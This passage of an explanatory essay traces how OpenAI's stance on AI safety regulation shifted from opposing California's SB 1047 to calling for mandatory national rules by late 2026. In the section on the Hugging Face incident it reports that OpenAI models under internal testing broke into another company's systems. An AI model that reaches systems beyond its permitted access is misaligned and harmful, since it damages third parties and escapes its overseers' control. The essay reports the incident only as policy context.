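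OpenAI's preference for a federal law doesn't explain why it opposed the only bill close to passing. SB 1047 would have given way to a federal law, so OpenAI could have accepted it until Congress acted, or asked Wiener to add an expiry date. By opposing the bill outright, OpenAI was in effect choosing voluntary commitments until Congress acted, and Kwon's letter included no fallback in case that took a long time.

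A more respectable objection was that a company can be willing to test its models and still not want a court to decide afterwards whether it took "reasonable care", when experts disagree about what good practice is. Amodei raised concerns of this sort. If Kwon had done so too, the point about voluntary commitments would have been much weaker, because OpenAI would have been objecting to the liability and not to the safety work. Instead, he argued almost entirely about which government should act, which gave the impression that OpenAI did not object to the duties themselves.

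Saunders and Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of more than inconsistency, writing that its complaints didn't seem to be in good faith. They had worked at the company, but they offered no direct evidence of its motives for opposing the bill. Those motives aren't clear from Kwon's letter either, because a company could have written it whether it sincerely wanted one national law or wanted no binding law for as long as possible.

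## What have Altman and OpenAI asked for since?

OpenAI's later proposals partly answer the question Kwon's letter left open. In March 2025, with a new administration in Washington, the company asked for voluntary testing and an end to state rules on frontier safety. By September 2026 it was asking Congress for compulsory rules. Its opposition to government approval before release hardly changed in that time, though its positions on testing, public disclosure and the preemption of state laws all did.

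### 2025: voluntary testing and no prior approval

When the White House was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed on the company's behalf that AI companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would oversee the arrangement, perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute. Companies that joined would get a single point of contact in Washington, classified intelligence about threats and an easier route to government contracts. They would also get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave the vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such a rule.

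Kwon argued in 2024 that the federal government, rather than California, should regulate these risks. Lehane's plan would have removed the state duties without replacing them with compulsory federal tests. The plan is the best evidence for the less charitable reading of Kwon's letter, although Lehane was also writing for an administration that wanted less regulation. Axios (2025), which interviewed Lehane that week, observed that the top AI companies had gone from begging for regulation to talking about growth and beating China.

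Altman was just as blunt on 8 May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race. After Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, attacked European regulation, Altman told the senators that he didn't want to live in Europe either. When Cruz asked about European-style prior approval, Altman called it "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, instead says that Altman rejected proposals to make developers vet their systems before release. Taken literally, that would include companies' own tests, but OpenAI was already running those, so Altman was probably objecting to government approval.

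Earlier in the hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell had asked the four witnesses, yes or no, whether NIST, the parent of the government's AI testing body, needed to set standards. "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," Altman said. The other three, from the chipmaker AMD, the computing company CoreWeave and Microsoft, all said yes. Cantwell seems to have had in mind technical standards like those behind the internet, so Altman was not opposing safety testing. Still, his answer was unenthusiastic for someone who had told Winfrey eight months earlier that government should get good at testing now. He did accept that there would be rules and that AI needed "some guardrails".

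California was meanwhile working on SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047 that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that the company originally opposed. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) lists it first among state laws that OpenAI "has supported". Both descriptions can be accurate for different dates. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 to ask for harmonised regulation, and it became more supportive of SB 53 once the law existed and other states were copying it.

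### The June 2026 order and OpenAI's blueprint

At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to let the government test their models for up to 30 days before full release. Companies could refuse. The order did not include a finished testing procedure. In mid-July, officials were already testing models but still working out the standards and timelines for tests of cyber abilities.

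Altman spent that week lobbying in Washington. He urged Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval before a release, according to people familiar with his message cited in The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. He wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more government scientists who understood cybersecurity and biological weapons. The Next Web concluded that he was in effect trying to keep the review voluntary. That conclusion doesn't match the detailed plan OpenAI published the same week, which would make the tests compulsory.

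OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint for a federal law, proposed that CAISI, the renamed safety institute, evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would examine what each model could do, how well its safeguards worked and what risk remained. It would then recommend changes, but its role was "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

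In the earlier example of a model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, CAISI would find the problem and recommend safeguards under the blueprint. OpenAI could still release the model the next day, provided it told the public what CAISI had found and what it had done in response. Few companies would want to publish that, because it could bring embarrassment and lawsuits, but this deterrent disappears if CAISI is short of staff and runs out of time. The blueprint would also ban federal agencies from using models that nobody has evaluated, which rewards a company for taking the test, whatever the result.

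OpenAI went furthest on disclosure. It asked that developers publish safety frameworks and risk reports, tell the authorities about critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and pay for an outside audit every year. Developers would face enforceable consequences for breaking these rules and would get no blanket protection from liability. In March 2025, Lehane had wanted liability protection as a reward for volunteering. Most of these duties, including the audits, resemble those in SB 1047.

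OpenAI still wanted federal law to preempt state law, but it offered much more in return. It proposed that Congress build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", and then override state laws on the same frontier risks. States would keep their powers over matters such as child safety and electricity.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed each provision of the blueprint and found that much of it relies on things that don't exist yet. There are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI left "severe risk" undefined, though the evaluations and the liability rules both depend on it. The institute's most serious worry was that Congress could override state laws with one sentence of legislation, while a working CAISI would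 take years to build, so there might be no functioning regime in between.

OpenAI had partly anticipated this, since it wanted preemption only with the federal framework "in place". But a framework can count as in place as soon as a president signs it, and under the blueprint the compulsory evaluations would start only once CAISI had enough expertise. A bill could close the gap by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI had completed its first evaluations, but OpenAI did not propose this.

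Some people who had expected little were pleased with the blueprint. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought it was not fully candid with readers about the scale of the problem but exceeded expectations "a lot".

### What Amodei, Altman and Hassabis proposed

Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic published its own framework alongside an essay by Dario Amodei. He proposed a testing regime like the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. By June 2026 he and Altman had more or less swapped positions. Altman had asked the Senate for licences in 2023, and Amodei had worried in 2024 that California's attorney general might overuse injunctions.

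In May 2026, OpenAI backed a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report. On 1 July, Altman set out a version of the idea in the Financial Times. He called for a "US-led international forum that establishes accepted standards" and gives "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would include government representatives and independent experts, and would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

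Access is an incentive for a country that has no frontier AI company, but much less of one for OpenAI, which already has the technology. In 2023, OpenAI had called for an international authority that could restrict the deployment of dangerous systems. Altman does not describe the forum as having that power.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a third proposal in mid-July, for an industry-funded standards body. Lehane called his ideas thoughtful. Industry money could get such a body running faster than an appropriation from Congress, but it would leave the body dependent on the companies it was judging. Amodei's proposal is the closest of the three to the comparison Altman made on television.

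In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised the three state laws but still warned other states against adding to them. He wrote that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. Kwon had made the same argument in 2024, but OpenAI now accepted the states' disclosure rules.

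### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The blueprint would have done little about this, because it would have required companies to report critical incidents "involving deployed models", and these models were still being tested. CAISI's evaluation would also have come too late, because it was due before public release and the break-in happened during internal testing.

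OpenAI changed its requests within weeks. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards". Lehane later said OpenAI had advocated that California require developers to give victims prompt written notice if a model under development got past another organisation's security without permission and reached protected systems or confidential information. This duty would have applied to OpenAI's own conduct a month earlier. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) links several such incidents, not all of them OpenAI's, to wider calls for tighter regulation.

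On 9 September Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He repeated the blueprint's main requests and also asked for compulsory monitoring for misalignment, which he defined as a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries. He also wanted governments to agree on safety thresholds at which development should slow or stop. Such thresholds are closer to a pass mark than anything in the blueprint, but he did not say who would order a company to stop.

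Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) presents this as a reversal. It was a reversal from March 2025, when Lehane wanted everything to be voluntary, but a smaller change from June 2026, when the blueprint already included mandatory evaluations and audits.

Stanciuc's report overstates the step by listing compulsory evaluation "gates" before deployment among the demands on Congress. Such gates would amount to something like prior approval, but Lehane mentioned one only as OpenAI's own practice. The company had introduced it for its Astra model, which had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside OpenAI.

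OpenAI's position on state regulation changed more clearly. Lehane endorsed four more California bills and admitted that OpenAI had declined to back some of them before the recent jump in capabilities. One of the four, SB 813, would let the state designate independent organisations to assess AI risks. He still preferred the federal government to do this, but eight weeks earlier he had warned states against technical reviews altogether. His September post also doesn't repeat the request for preemption, although it refers readers to the blueprint, which contains it.

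OpenAI's autumn statements were broader and less specific. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger security standards across the industry and promised proposals on "pacing the frontier". On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there was reason to limit how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. They also proposed that progress past each of a series of capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

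The second principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as aircraft certification puts it on the manufacturer. But the FAA decides whether a manufacturer has proved its case, and the principle names nobody to do that for AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since the post at least publicly commits to the idea of a limit, but he was right that the two principles don't specify what the limit is.

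### Would such rules favour OpenAI?

Critics of AI regulation have long suspected that large companies ask for rules because their smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Stanciuc raised this suspicion about the September proposals, saying that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Annual audits, security against spies and round-the-clock monitoring cost roughly the same however many users a developer has, so they burden new companies most. A single federal law would also spare the largest companies from following fifty different state laws.

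Lehane replied that the rules should cover only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and leave out start-ups and researchers who are nowhere near the frontier. He also argued against using safety rules to restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download. Finally, he argued that the frontier companies now largely write their own safety rules, so public standards and outside checks would take power away from those companies.

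This is a good answer for the ordinary start-up, which would have no new duties. It doesn't help a company that is about to catch up with OpenAI, because it would face the full costs just as it became a serious competitor. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed to a subtler form of influence, since under the blueprint CAISI would develop its measurements with the firms being measured. A company that helps write a test is likely to do well on it. But a firm that only wanted to burden its rivals probably wouldn't ask for a duty to notify the victims of its own models. The capture argument is more persuasive about what OpenAI left out, above all a government veto, than about the duties it asked for.

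### The bills of December 2026

In mid-September, Lehane told lawmakers at a round table in Washington that OpenAI supported the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier AI that was then bipartisan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version, so OpenAI's endorsement does not automatically apply to it.

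By 4 December the revised bill was competing with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and all differ from OpenAI's blueprint on the points OpenAI had defended longest.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Can government stop a release? | State laws |
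|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | No | Federal law overrides those on frontier safety |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Yes, if a model is dangerous | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Yes, and every advanced model needs approval | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, if a model looks unacceptably dangerous | Stronger ones survive |

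OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it supports any of these texts. Its earlier statements suggest that it would accept the FRONTIER Act most readily, because that bill sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on the independent audits that Lehane praised. The MONITOR Act would create the licensing system that Altman proposed in 2023 and lobbied against in June 2026. However, Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that June's voluntary review had come to work like an approval system within six months.

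The SAFE AI Act would be the hardest test of what Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November, because it would give the government the authority to enforce a limit like the one they called for. It is the only one of the three that would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight of AI research. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt development. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if it was not exactly what the company would have designed.
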